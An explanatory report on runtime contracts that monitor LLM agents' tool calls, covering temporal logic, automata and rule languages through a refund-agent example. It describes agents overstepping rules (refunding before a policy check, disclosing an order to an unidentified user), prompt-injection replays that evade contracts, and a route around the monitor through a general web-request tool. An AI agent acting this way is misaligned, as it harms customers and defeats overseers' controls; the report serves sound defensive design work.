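# Runtime contracts for LLM agents: ordering rules, retry limits and approval gates on tool calls

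## What is a runtime contract for an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that lets such a model choose actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file, sending an email or paying out money. A runtime contract is an explicit rule about those actions, written so that a program can check it while the agent runs. Some contracts require one action before another. Others limit how often the agent may try something, or hold a risky step until a person approves it. Developers very often put the same rules in the model's written instructions, but instructions alone don't check whether the model follows them. With a contract, separate software compares the agent's next action with the rule before the agent takes it.

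### The agent loop

The agent framework, the software around the model, runs a loop. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into steps called infer, invoke, execute, feedback and terminate. In the infer step, the framework sends the model its context, which is everything so far, including its instructions, the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with text. In the invoke step, the framework checks that text for a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. In the execute step, it runs the tool. In the feedback step, it adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again. If the model replies without a tool call, the framework passes the reply to the user and terminates.

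Only the execute step changes anything outside the conversation. Between the model's request and that step, ordinary code can inspect the complete tool call, and most runtime contracts apply at this point.

The checking code needs a trace, which is an ordered record of the agent's tool calls with their arguments and results. Kamath and colleagues also store with each call some facts about the outside world just before it, such as which customer owns an order, because the arguments alone are often not enough to determine whether a call is proper.

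A predicate is a yes-or-no test on a call, its result, the session state or a counter. "The tool is the refund tool" is a predicate, and so is "the agent has made fewer than two refund calls". In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) require predicates to be deterministic and evaluated without a model, so that the same trace always gets the same answer. Code can test a call's name and arguments before the tool runs, but it can test the result only afterwards, when it is too late to prevent an effect such as a payment, and hiding the result from the model does not undo it.

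The monitor is the program that reads the trace and decides, for each rule, whether the agent has kept it, broken it or left it open. The open verdict is easy to forget. Suppose an agent must send a confirmation after every refund. Right after the refund it has not broken the rule, because the confirmation may still come, and only the end of the session settles the matter. (Researchers usually make such statements about order precise in temporal logic, a formal language for "before", "always" and "eventually".)

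### A refund agent with three rules

Take an invented customer-service agent for an online shop. It has four tools: `find_user`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_confirmation`. The shop wants it to keep three rules:

1. Check the policy before refunding.
2. Make at most two refund attempts.
3. Get a person's approval for any refund above $100.

One afternoon it produces this trace:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
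|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user(email="ana@example.com")` | user 4471, order 812 |
| 2 | `issue_refund(order=812, amount=60)` | error: payment service unavailable |
| 3 | `check_policy(order=812)` | refund allowed, up to $60 |
| 4 | `issue_refund(order=812, amount=60)` | refunded |
| 5 | `send_confirmation(user=4471)` | sent |

At step 2 the agent tried to pay the customer before it had checked the policy, and the money stayed in the shop's account only because the payment service failed. No single line looks wrong, since the tools exist, the order is real, the amount is under the approval threshold, and the customer was entitled to her money. The final outcome is also correct.

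Steps 2 and 4 are identical calls, so a checker that looks at one call at a time has to treat them alike. Blocking both would prevent the agent from ever issuing a refund, and allowing both would leave the first rule unenforced. The checker can tell them apart only by using the trace, which records what happened before each call. The retry limit also depends on this history. If step 4 had failed too, a third identical call would have broken the second rule. The approval rule can be only partly checked from the call itself, which shows that $150 is more than $100 but not whether a person has given approval.

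Kamath and colleagues give a less artificial case from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity first. A user asks to return a camera and supplies an order number. The agent had a guard, DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent's output against a written policy. The agent still looked up the order immediately and disclosed the details to someone it had not identified. Most of such an agent's work is looking up orders, so the call alone gives little sign of a violation. This is a single example, chosen to motivate the researchers' own system, and it does not show how often such guards fail.

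Many useful rules need no history, and a contract may contain them alongside rules that do. For example, the rule language of Kamath and colleagues can also express that a delete tool must never receive a particular path, and a checker can decide from the call alone whether it breaks that rule.

### Schemas, permissions, sandboxes and filters

Agents already run behind several other kinds of check, and it is fair to ask whether one of them would have caught step 2.

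An argument schema specifies what arguments a call must contain and their types. Here, it requires both `order`, a whole number, and `amount`, a number. Step 2 meets these requirements. *Contract2Tool* (2026) explains how a contract differs: "Schemas describe how to call a tool; contracts describe when the tool is appropriate". Kamath and colleagues also separate the two in their code, which checks the argument types first and then the rules.

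Before a session starts, static permissions determine which tools the agent may use. Withholding a tool is the strongest protection against its misuse, because the agent then cannot call it. But a refund agent needs the refund tool, and a static permission lets it call that tool at step 2 as well as at step 4.

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach, such as files, other processes or the network. It suits agents that execute code. It does little to control refunds, because the agent must be able to reach the payment service to issue them. Some products described as sandboxed also provide less isolation than the term implies. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, Codewhale, that runs a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contains a certain kind of code block. The documentation calls this feature "sandboxed", but it has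 no sandbox and requires no approval.

A content filter checks text going into or out of the model for things like abuse, private data or signs of an attack. A request to refund $60 on order 812 contains nothing of that kind.

Runtime contracts also miss some attacks. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection. In 82% of the attacks that their contracts missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. The injected text only distracted the agent or got it to write something in its reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call, but the arguments were all legitimate values. A monitor of tool calls cannot detect the first group, and it can detect the second only if someone has written a rule that covers it. A contract therefore supplements the filter and the sandbox but does not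 replace them.

### Design by Contract, and what changes with a model

The idea predates LLMs. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, set out a method for writing reliable software in which every routine has explicit terms. In his example, a client gives a Paris courier a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. In software, the caller must ensure that the precondition holds when it makes the call, and the routine must then ensure that the postcondition holds when it returns. The contract also includes class invariants, which are conditions that every object of a class must satisfy whenever other code can observe it.

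The refund rules fit this vocabulary fairly well. "Check the policy first" is a precondition of `issue_refund`, and "at most two attempts" resembles an invariant of the session.

Meyer's reasoning about violations fits LLM agents much less well. He treated a broken precondition as a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition as a bug in the routine. Since the caller is responsible for the precondition, the routine should not test for it; he thought checking everything everywhere made programs more complicated and less reliable. Checking contracts at run time was mainly a debugging aid. In its tutorial on Meyer's programming language Eiffel, Eiffel Software advises developers to turn monitoring off, or limit it to preconditions, in most final releases. The conditions always hold in a correct program, so checking them makes no difference.

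When the caller is a language model, its behaviour is not fixed by code, varies between runs, and can be steered by whatever text it reads, as Weng and colleagues point out. If the model skips `check_policy` in one run out of fifty, the developer has no faulty line to fix. Testing can estimate how often this happens but cannot show that it never will. The monitor therefore has to stay on in production, where it enforces the rule instead of serving as a debugging aid.

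The Eiffel tutorial limits contracts to the relationship between two software modules and leaves erroneous user input to ordinary tests in the code. By that standard, a model's tool call should be treated like user input, which contracts don't cover. A purist could reasonably call runtime contracts for agents input validation that also keeps track of earlier calls. They keep Meyer's practice of stating each side's obligations explicitly, separate from the code that carries them out.

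Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, translates each term for agents. Preconditions become the evidence and authority that the agent must have before it acts. Postconditions become a set of acceptable outcomes, since two good runs may differ in wording and route. Invariants become prohibitions that something outside the model enforces. Song also distinguishes a lookup that found nothing from one that failed, which matters for the first refund rule. If `check_policy` times out, the agent has still called it, so a rule that requires only the call would count the policy as checked. The rule must require an answer that permits the refund.

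Xiao and colleagues keep the original's two-sided structure by giving each contract an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. The policy service must supply valid authorisations, and if it does, the agent must stay within them. If the service supplies invalid ones, the monitor can report a failed assumption instead of a violation by the agent.

Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. They graded each constraint by how firmly the program enforces it: stated only in the prompt, checked in code, or impossible to violate because the capability is missing. Of the constraints placed in the prompt, 67% were stated only there. Some kind of check existed both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 5.3% of the sites met every constraint that the researchers thought they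 needed. The 5.3% figure is harsh because there were between five and six expected constraints per site, missing one fails the site, and LLM agents (running on GPT-5.6 Sol, with human reviewers) derived the expectations. The share of expected constraints that went unmet, 63%, is probably a better guide to current practice.

A violation also needs a different response. In Eiffel it raises an exception, and the routine may retry. An example in Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* sets a retry limit, giving up on a network transmission after 100 failures. An agent framework can explain the refusal to the caller in words, which has no parallel in Eiffel. In the system of Xiao and colleagues, the model might read that "the action issue_refund was rejected: call check_policy first", and then do so.

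### Other uses of the word

Anyone who searches the literature for "agent contracts" will find at least four different things, and they overlap.

Some authors use "contract" to mean the interface of a single tool. *ToolGate* (2026) gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition, skips tools whose precondition does not hold in the current state, and records a result only if it satisfies the postcondition. *Contract2Tool* tries to learn such conditions from evidence about each tool. Other authors apply the contract to the model call. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) sets requirements on the type and meaning of the model's inputs and outputs, and tries to repair outputs that fail.

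In *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a contract is largely a budget that limits how much an agent may consume and how long it may run. When one agent delegates work to another, the delegated budgets must fit inside the original one. This notion of a contract comes from the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a scheme for handing out tasks among programs, rather than from Meyer's design by contract.

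In the remaining, behavioural sense, a contract is a set of rules on what the agent does over a whole session, but the scope of these rules varies. Song's contract is a document that a business owner signs off, and it includes quality standards that another model grades. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses hard and soft invariants and recovery mechanisms, and defines satisfaction of the contract probabilistically. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines rules on tools and state changes, and routes the agent's calls through a separate component called the Airlock.

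From here on, this report uses "runtime contract" in the narrow behavioural sense of an explicit, machine-checkable rule on an agent's tool calls, evaluated while the agent runs. This includes budgets that cap tool calls, such as the two-attempt limit, and tool preconditions that a program tests before the call. It excludes standards that need a model to grade them. Any given trace either breaks the rule or doesn't, but we can find out how often an agent produces violating traces only by measurement.

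## How is "call A before B" made precise and checked?

To apply the shop's first rule, "check the policy before refunding", a program needs more detail than a new employee would. It must decide whether the rule holds when nobody asks for a refund, when the policy check times out, and when the agent checks one order and then refunds another. Researchers settle these cases by writing the rule as a formula in temporal logic and converting the formula into a small state machine that processes the trace one call at a time.

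### Four operators on a finite trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for describing concurrent programs, and its usual version assumes that a run never ends. That suits an operating system, but an agent's session stops. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the version for runs that do end, LTLf. Its formulas combine predicates using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators. At any given call in the trace:

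- `X p` (next) is true if there is a next call and `p` is true of it.
- `F p` (eventually) is true if `p` is true of this call or of some later one.
- `G p` (always) is true if `p` is true of this call and of every later one.
- `p U q` (until) is true if `q` is true of this call or some later one, and `p` is true of every call before that, starting from this one.

A trace satisfies a rule if the formula is true at the first call.

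At the last call in a trace, `X p` is false whatever `p` is, because there is no next call. So LTLf also has a weak next operator, written here as `N p`, which is true if `p` is true of the next call or if there is no next call. The distinction is unnecessary on infinite traces because every call has a next one.

### The refund rule as a formula

Write `refund` for the predicate "this is a call to `issue_refund`" and `check` for "this is a call to `check_policy`". Xiao and colleagues formalise the rule like this, apart from the shorter names:

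`(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund`

In words, either the agent makes no refund call until it has called the policy check, or it makes no refund call at all.

The second half is needed because "until" requires the check to happen. Suppose a customer only wants to know when her parcel will arrive. The agent calls `find_user` and answers her, and the session ends with no refund and no policy check. `¬refund U check` is false of this trace because `check` is never true, so without the second half, the rule would report a violation even though the agent did nothing wrong. It would report the same false violation in every session with neither a refund nor a policy check. A session in which the agent checks the policy and then declines the refund passes under either version. Xiao and colleagues use the short form in one example, but they state there that the rule requires an approval to occur.

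In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) catalogued common requirements with ready-made formulas for each. The refund rule is an instance of their precedence pattern. The pattern's LTL version amounts to "if a refund ever happens, then no refund happens until a check has", which is logically equivalent to the refund rule's formula. To test the catalogue, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, and 511 fitted one of the patterns. More than half came from the three researchers, their collaborators and their students, who also wrote more of the specifications that fitted no pattern than outsiders did. About ten of the 555 were plainly wrong, because the formula either did not match its prose description or made no sense.

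The rule is shorter when written in terms of what happened before the refund. In past-time LTL, `O p` means "`p` was true at this call or an earlier one". The monitor tests `refund → O check` at every call, and a session without refunds passes automatically. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that checks such past-time rules over LLM conversations. According to *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020), formulas that use only past operators can express exactly what LTLf can, and compiling them into automata takes exponentially less computation. Translating between the two forms is computationally demanding, though, so an author gets this benefit only by writing the rule in the past form from the start.

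### Running the rule as an automaton

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads calls. The automaton for the refund rule needs three states and starts in `unchecked`.

| Current state | on `check_policy` | on `issue_refund` | on any other call | May the session end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `unchecked` | `checked` | `broken` | `unchecked` | yes |
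| `checked` | `checked` | `checked` | `checked` | yes |
| `broken` | `broken` | `broken` | `broken` | no |

Here is how the automaton processes two sessions. In session A, the agent follows the ordering rule. Session B starts like the earlier example, in which the agent tried to refund order 812 too soon.

| Step | Session A | State after the call | Session B | State after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
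| 1 | `find_user` | `unchecked` | `find_user` | `unchecked` |
| 2 | `check_policy` | `checked` | `issue_refund` | `broken`: **stopped here** |
| 3 | `issue_refund` | `checked` | | |
| 4 | `send_confirmation` | `checked` | | |

The monitor computes the new state before the tool runs, so in session B the request never reaches the payment service. ContrAgent, the system of Xiao and colleagues, then removes the rejected call from the monitored trace, which returns the rule to `unchecked`. If the model then calls `check_policy` and repeats the refund request, the automaton is in `checked` and the monitor allows the call.

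Replaying the original recording gives a different result. The call at step 2 has already happened and can't be blocked, so the automaton enters `broken` at that step and stays there, even after the policy check at step 3.

Dropping `G ¬refund` from the formula changes only one cell of the transition table, so that a session may no longer end in `unchecked`. The transitions stay the same, so a monitor that only blocks calls would behave identically with the wrong formula, and a developer who tested only the blocking would not notice the mistake. It would show up when someone scored finished sessions and found hundreds of false violations.

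Automata can get much bigger than this. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives the worst-case size of a deterministic automaton as doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This growth hardly matters for rules as short as the refund rule, but it is a good reason not to combine a whole policy manual into one formula.

### What "before" leaves open

The automaton moves to `checked` as soon as the agent calls `check_policy`, even if the call times out, so `check` should instead mean "`check_policy` returned permission to refund". ContrAgent can evaluate this condition because it adds each result to the record of the call that produced it, and the result is normally available when the agent proposes the refund. If a single model reply contains both calls, the framework has to finish the check before it decides whether to allow the refund.

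The two calls must also concern the same thing. Kamath and colleagues give a careful version of the rule that an agent must identify a customer before looking up an order. It requires an earlier lookup of the user by email and adds three conditions: the lookup did not return "user not found", the user it returned owns the order, and the order exists. With only the ordering rule, a thief could identify himself truthfully and then ask for somebody else's order, because the calls would still come in the approved sequence.

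An ordering rule may also need to limit how old the earlier call can be. If a session stays open overnight, yesterday's policy check may no longer be valid. LTLf can count calls, so a contract author can nest `X` to require a check within the last three calls, but the logic has no clock. ContrAgent has a predicate for the time elapsed since an event, which it reads from timestamps that the framework records. Xiao and colleagues treat this predicate as an implementation feature and leave it out of their formal model. Limits on rates are even harder to express. According to *SoK*, past-time LTL can express "an alarm fires within k steps", but limiting the rate of false alarms over a rolling window requires arithmetic that the plain logic lacks.

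The gap most likely to cost money is repetition. In the automaton above nothing leads out of `checked`, so one policy check unlocks every later refund in the session. Dwyer and colleagues warn in their catalogue that the precedence pattern does not pair the events one to one. If the shop wants a fresh check for each refund, the rule needs a second clause, joined to the original with "and":

`G(refund → N((¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund))`

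The stricter rule applies the original rule again from the next call after any refund. It needs the weak next `N` because with `X` a session that ended on a refund would count as a violation. The only change to the automaton is that `issue_refund` now leads from `checked` back to `unchecked`. On the trace `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `issue_refund`, the original rule allows all three calls, and the stricter one stops the third.

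The stricter rule may be too strict, however. If the payment service fails and the agent retries the refund, the monitor blocks the retry until the agent checks the policy again, because the failed attempt used up the first check. A shop that considers this unnecessary can let only a successful refund use up the check. Someone has to choose between the two rules, because "check the policy before refunding" doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts.

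### Order numbers

The automaton reads only whether certain predicates are true, so it can't use "this is a refund" to match a refund to its check by order number. That predicate is equally true of order 812 and order 813. An author could define separate predicates for each order, but with n orders the automaton would then need at least 2^n states, because it has to distinguish every possible set of orders that the agent has already checked. For any two different sets, some order belongs to only one of them, and the monitor must permit that order's refund in one case and block it in the other. Ten orders require at least 1,024 states, and twenty require more than a million. A shop also doesn't know its future order numbers, so no finite list of predicates would be complete.

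Monitors usually keep the data outside the automaton. ContrAgent stores facts needed across events in named slots called context keys. A rule can save the order number from a successful policy check, and a predicate can then compare it with the refund's order number. The automaton still receives only true or false, so it stays small. ContrAgent handles counters the same way. If a slot holds only one value and the agent checks order 812, then checks 813, and then refunds 812, the monitor blocks a legitimate refund because the saved number is now 813.

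The monitor can instead run one small automaton per order. It starts a new copy when an order number first appears and passes that copy only the calls that concern that order. Memory then grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with the number of orders in the session.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), the classic study of what monitors can do, allows automata to have infinitely many states and describes them with ordinary program variables. Its access-control example keeps sets of users, objects and rights, and updates them as the program runs. Schneider saw no reason to expect real policies to need much storage. A refund rule in this style keeps a set of checked orders, adds an order when its check succeeds, and refuses any refund whose order isn't in the set. This is probably the best solution for the refund agent, and it takes only a few lines of code.

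Finally, a rule can refer to data. First-order temporal logics have variables, so a rule can require, for every order o, that a check of o come before any refund of o. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies such a logic, with time limits, to agent-security benchmarks. The paper finds that these policies can discriminate better where the trace contains enough data, but that they then depend on content an attacker can write into. For example, if an order number used in a comparison came from an email, the email's writer chose one of the values being compared. Other systems, including that of Kamath and colleagues, use a general-purpose logic solver to check the rule. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that makes each decision with a single solver query, from which it can also identify the offending call.

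### Obligations and pending verdicts

The shop might also want a confirmation after every refund. An obligation like this has its own formula:

`G(refund → F confirm)`

Dwyer and colleagues call this the response pattern, and it was by far the most common in their survey, with 245 examples against 26 for precedence. The examples came from areas such as hardware, communication protocols and operating systems, where engineers wanted to prove in advance that every request gets an answer. The pattern is harder to check with a monitor that works during the run.

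However long the trace gets after a refund, one more call could still supply the confirmation, so no prefix of the session can break the rule for good. Runtime verification usually splits the "open" verdict in two, which gives four verdicts on a prefix:

- permanently satisfied, if every possible continuation satisfies the rule;
- temporarily satisfied, if the rule would hold were the session to end now, but a later call could break it;
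- temporarily violated, if the rule would fail were the session to end now, but a later call could repair it;
- permanently violated, if no continuation can satisfy the rule.

In session A, the verdicts on the original ordering rule and the obligation develop as follows.

| After the call | Check before refund | Confirmation after refund |
|---|---|---|
| `find_user` | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
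| `check_policy` | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| `issue_refund` | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| `send_confirmation` | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied |

The obligation never becomes permanent in either direction, because the agent can always issue another refund and can always send another confirmation.

These four verdicts came to agents from business-process software. Declare is a language for business processes in which an analyst lists constraints on the order of activities instead of drawing one fixed flowchart. It is based on LTLf because a business process, such as an insurance claim, is supposed to finish. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) showed how to build a single automaton that outputs the correct verdict after each event, and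 implemented it in a tool for analysing business processes. Their method also handles rules about other rules, such as a compensation constraint, which takes effect only once another constraint is permanently violated. An agent's developer could use one to require a report to a supervisor after any refund issued without the required check.

ContrAgent combines the verdicts on a contract's assumption and its guarantee into one of three values:

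- IDLE means that the assumption is permanently violated, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- FAIL means that the guarantee is permanently violated while the assumption is not.
- ACTIVE covers everything else.

In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a contract limits refunds to $42, and an agent that already has approval proposes $50. The guarantee can no longer be satisfied, so the value drops to FAIL and the monitor blocks the call before it runs. ACTIVE covers both a contract with a confirmation still outstanding and one whose guarantee can no longer be broken. When the session ends, the monitor evaluates the assumption and guarantee formulas on the complete trace. A contract that the agent has kept finishes as ACTIVE, one with a broken assumption as IDLE, and one with an unmet obligation as FAIL. In a replay, if the guarantee fails early and the assumption fails later,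 the value changes from FAIL to IDLE, which is why Xiao and colleagues call the attribution of blame conditional until the trace is complete.

An obligation therefore needs a check at the end of the session, when ContrAgent sends the model a message listing whatever is still pending. ContrAgent can also require the follow-up immediately. The rule `G(refund → X confirm)` makes confirmation the only acceptable next call after a refund, so the monitor can reject anything else, but this also prevents the agent from looking up the customer's address in between.

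A single confirmation after any number of refunds satisfies `G(refund → F confirm)`, so if each customer needs a separate message, the rule has to match confirmations to refunds by order number. People who learned LTL on infinite traces may also mistakenly write `G F confirm` to require that confirmations keep recurring. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, this formula requires only that the last call be a confirmation.

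### Updating the formula after each call

ContrAgent keeps a residual formula, which expresses what the rest of the session must satisfy, and rewrites it after each call. This avoids re-evaluating every rule on the whole trace at each call, which would take more work as the session went on. It also avoids building the full automaton.

The monitor rewrites the formula using the definition of "until", by which `p U q` is true now if `q` is true now, or if `p` is true now and `p U q` is true from the next call on. It fills in the predicates it can already evaluate and simplifies what remains. For the refund rule, a call to `find_user` makes both `refund` and `check` false, which leaves the formula unchanged. A call to `check_policy` reduces the formula to "true", and the monitor stops checking that rule. If the agent calls `issue_refund` first, the formula reduces to "false" and the monitor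 blocks the call.

The obligation starts as `G(refund → F confirm)`. After a refund it becomes

`F confirm ∧ G(refund → F confirm)`

which is the original rule plus one debt. A confirmation pays the debt and restores the original. If the agent makes five refunds in a row, the monitor gets five copies of `F confirm`, and they simplify to one. The residual is as short after four thousand calls as after four, so the cost of a call depends on the rule and on evaluating its predicates, and the length of the trace doesn't matter. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues describe the system of Kamath and colleagues as solving a query over the trace at each call.

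The residual also simplifies the check at the end of a run. Once no calls are left, any formula of the form `F p` is false and any of the form `G p` is true. A run that ends with `F confirm` outstanding therefore fails. The run where the customer only asked about her parcel passes because `G ¬refund` is true.

This technique, called progression, can detect permanent violations late. ContrAgent reports one when the residual simplifies to "false", but a formula can be impossible to satisfy without simplifying that far. For example, a contract might require a confirmation after every refund and forbid all messages once the customer has closed her account. The agent issues a refund, and the customer closes her account before the confirmation goes out. The residual now contains both `F confirm` and `G ¬confirm`, which no continuation can satisfy together, but a simplifier that doesn't compare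 the two will keep both until the session ends. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the delay, though the permanent violations ContrAgent reports are always real.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

A blocking monitor can't guarantee the confirmation, whatever algorithm it uses. Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done in another run.

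From this he derived three requirements. First, it must be possible to judge each run separately. This excludes strict rules on information flow, because whether a reply leaks a secret depends on what the reply would have been if the secret had been different. Second, if the beginning of a run breaks the policy, every continuation must break it too. If a run that stops after the refund is unacceptable, the monitor can't allow the refund and wait for a confirmation, because the program might stop first. Third, any run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which state that some definite bad thing never happens. A halting monitor can't enforce a policy that isn't a safety property.

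"Check before refund", the two-attempt limit and the approval gate are all safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) give access rules that depend on history as a standard example of safety properties. "Confirm after every refund" is not a safety property. Schneider's example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

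Agents can do the same. A model may ignore ContrAgent's reminder and end the session. The monitor can then record a FAIL but can't send the confirmation email. Unlike Schneider's monitor, a framework that can make calls itself can avoid this problem. If the confirmation matters, the simplest design is to have the refund tool send it, so that the decision isn't left to the model.

Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original, at the risk of forbidding harmless runs. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every refund ensures that none is issued without confirmation, but it also blocks the confirmed ones. He also shows that several monitors running side by side enforce all their policies together, so a shop with many rules can give each one its own monitor.

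A monitor can't enforce some safety properties because it can't control the relevant event. For example, "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for a confirmation" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the monitor terminates the agent. If the limit is a number of calls instead, the monitor can enforce it by refusing the call that would exceed it. The monitor can also enforce a limit on the minutes between a policy check and a refund, since it only has to refuse a refund that comes too late.

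ContrAgent refuses a forbidden call and explains why instead of terminating the agent. Schneider considered this option and concluded that letting monitors notify the program as well as halt it would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. However, it does help agents finish more tasks.

All of this assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider's example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file, works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. For the refund agent, `refund` means a call to `issue_refund`. If the agent can also reach the payment service through a general tool for web requests, it can refund money that way, and the automaton will stay in `unchecked`.

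## How do the rule languages for agents differ?

Developers usually write rules in an enforcement tool's language instead of building an automaton or writing a temporal formula by hand. The tool then checks the agent's calls against those rules. The languages differ mainly in what a rule can refer to, such as earlier calls, their results or the shop's database. Several also let the developer choose what happens when the agent breaks a rule, which temporal logic doesn't specify.

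### The refund rule in three notations

The careful version of the shop's first rule requires the agent to check the policy for an order and receive permission before refunding that same order.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, build each rule from a trigger, a check and a response:

```
rule @check_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    !policy_allows_refund
enforce
    llm_self_examine
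end
```

The trigger is an event, here the moment before a call to `issue_refund`. The check is a list of predicates, and the agent violates the rule if all of them are true at that moment. Because the check describes what is forbidden, a programmer used to writing what must be true has to remember to add `!`, which means "not". The last part is the response, here a request that the model think again.

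AgentSpec has no operators for the order of events, such as "before", so someone has to write the ordering requirement as a Python function, `policy_allows_refund`. The function receives the user's request and the agent's trajectory, searches the trajectory for a successful check of the right order, and returns true or false. Python can express nearly anything, and Wang and colleagues use AgentSpec for robots and self-driving cars as well as for agents that run code. But an auditor has to read the Python to learn what the rule requires, and a logic solver can't analyse it.

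Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, has ordering in the language itself:

```
before(
    issue_refund(order=o1), True,
    f:check_policy(order=o2),
    o1 == o2 && contains(output(f), "refund allowed")
)
```

The first line selects refund calls, and `True` applies the rule to all of them. A condition in its place could exempt small amounts. The next line requires an earlier policy check and labels it `f`, so that the last line can refer to its result. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, roughly as follows:

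`∀t. tool(t) = issue_refund → ∃t′. t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = check_policy ∧ order(t′) = order(t) ∧ permits(output(t′))`

The formula requires that for every refund at time t, there is a policy check for the same order at an earlier time t′, with a result that permits the refund. It compares the two calls' order numbers directly, so it works for any number of orders and avoids the very large automaton that separate predicates for each order would need.

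Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a query language for databases, in their system FORGE. In their notation the rule could look like this:

```
PolicyAllows(o) :-
    CurrentDepends(id),
    ToolResult(id, "check_policy", args),
    o = argument(args, "order"),
    SentMessage(id, msg),
    str_contains(msg.contents, "refund allowed").

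Deny(a) :-
    Actions(a),
    is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
    not PolicyAllows(tool_arg(a, "order")).
```

Here `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first rule collects the orders for which a policy check has permitted a refund, and the second denies a refund of any other order. FORGE blocks a call if it can derive a denial, and otherwise allows it if it can derive an explicit permission. If it can derive neither, it applies the developer's chosen default. Datalog evaluation always finishes, which is useful when a customer is waiting, and it gives a unique answer.

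The Datalog version needs no counterpart to `t′ < t` because FORGE evaluates the rules just before the proposed call runs, when every check in its database has already happened.

Both the Agent-C version and the Datalog version search the policy tool's result for a phrase that also appears in "no refund allowed", so they would treat that refusal as permission. A tool that returns yes or no in a separate field avoids the problem.

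### Earlier calls and causes

`CurrentDepends` restricts the search to events that may have influenced the proposed refund. FORGE records these influences in a graph. When a model produces a message, for example, the graph links that message to everything in the history that the model received.

This differs from "earlier in the trace" mainly when there are several agents. Suppose one agent checks the policy and another issues the refund without ever receiving the result. FORGE doesn't count the check, because it came earlier but had no influence on the refund. Palumbo and colleagues use a stricter form of this requirement in a system whose agents query a database of drug labels. Each agent needs a supervisor's approval, and an approval counts only for the agent session that obtained it.

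The graph records a dependency wherever one may exist, so it can include links where there is no real dependency. Palumbo and colleagues call these surplus links conservative because they may lead to stronger blocking. This holds for rules that block a call because of something in its past, such as an untrusted document. The refund rule instead allows a call because of an earlier check, so a surplus link can only make it more lenient, by counting a check that the refunding agent never used.

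A confirmation can influence a call without matching it. FORGE's rules for an airline agent require the user's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but the confirmation may occur anywhere in the earlier conversation and need not concern that reservation, so a "yes" about one reservation can allow a change to another. In the rules for a retail agent, an earlier confirmation counts only if it is tied to the same order and the agent's proposal matches the call's arguments.

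### What Agent-C's solver tests

Besides `before`, Agent-C has four other predicates:

- `after` requires that one call follow every instance of another, which makes it an obligation.
- `seq` requires that two calls both happen, in a given order.
- `forall` requires every call to a tool to meet a condition.
- `exists` requires at least one call that meets a condition.

A refund rule written with `seq` would fail every session without a refund. If the shop wants `find_user`, then `check_policy`, then `issue_refund`, two `before` rules can enforce that order, but they also stop the agent from checking the policy for an anonymous visitor who only wants to know whether she could return a camera.

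When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses Z3, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, to check whether some continuation of the trace can satisfy every rule. If so, it allows the call. Requiring *every* continuation to satisfy the rules would be too strict, since a future call could nearly always break one.

Agent-C marks the end of a session with an end event, after which no more calls can occur. Suppose an `after` rule requires a confirmation for each refund. Right after the refund, Z3 can find a continuation that contains the confirmation, so the trace passes. If the model then tries to finish without sending one, Agent-C adds the end event and repeats the test. No continuation can now contain the confirmation, so the session ends with an error status.

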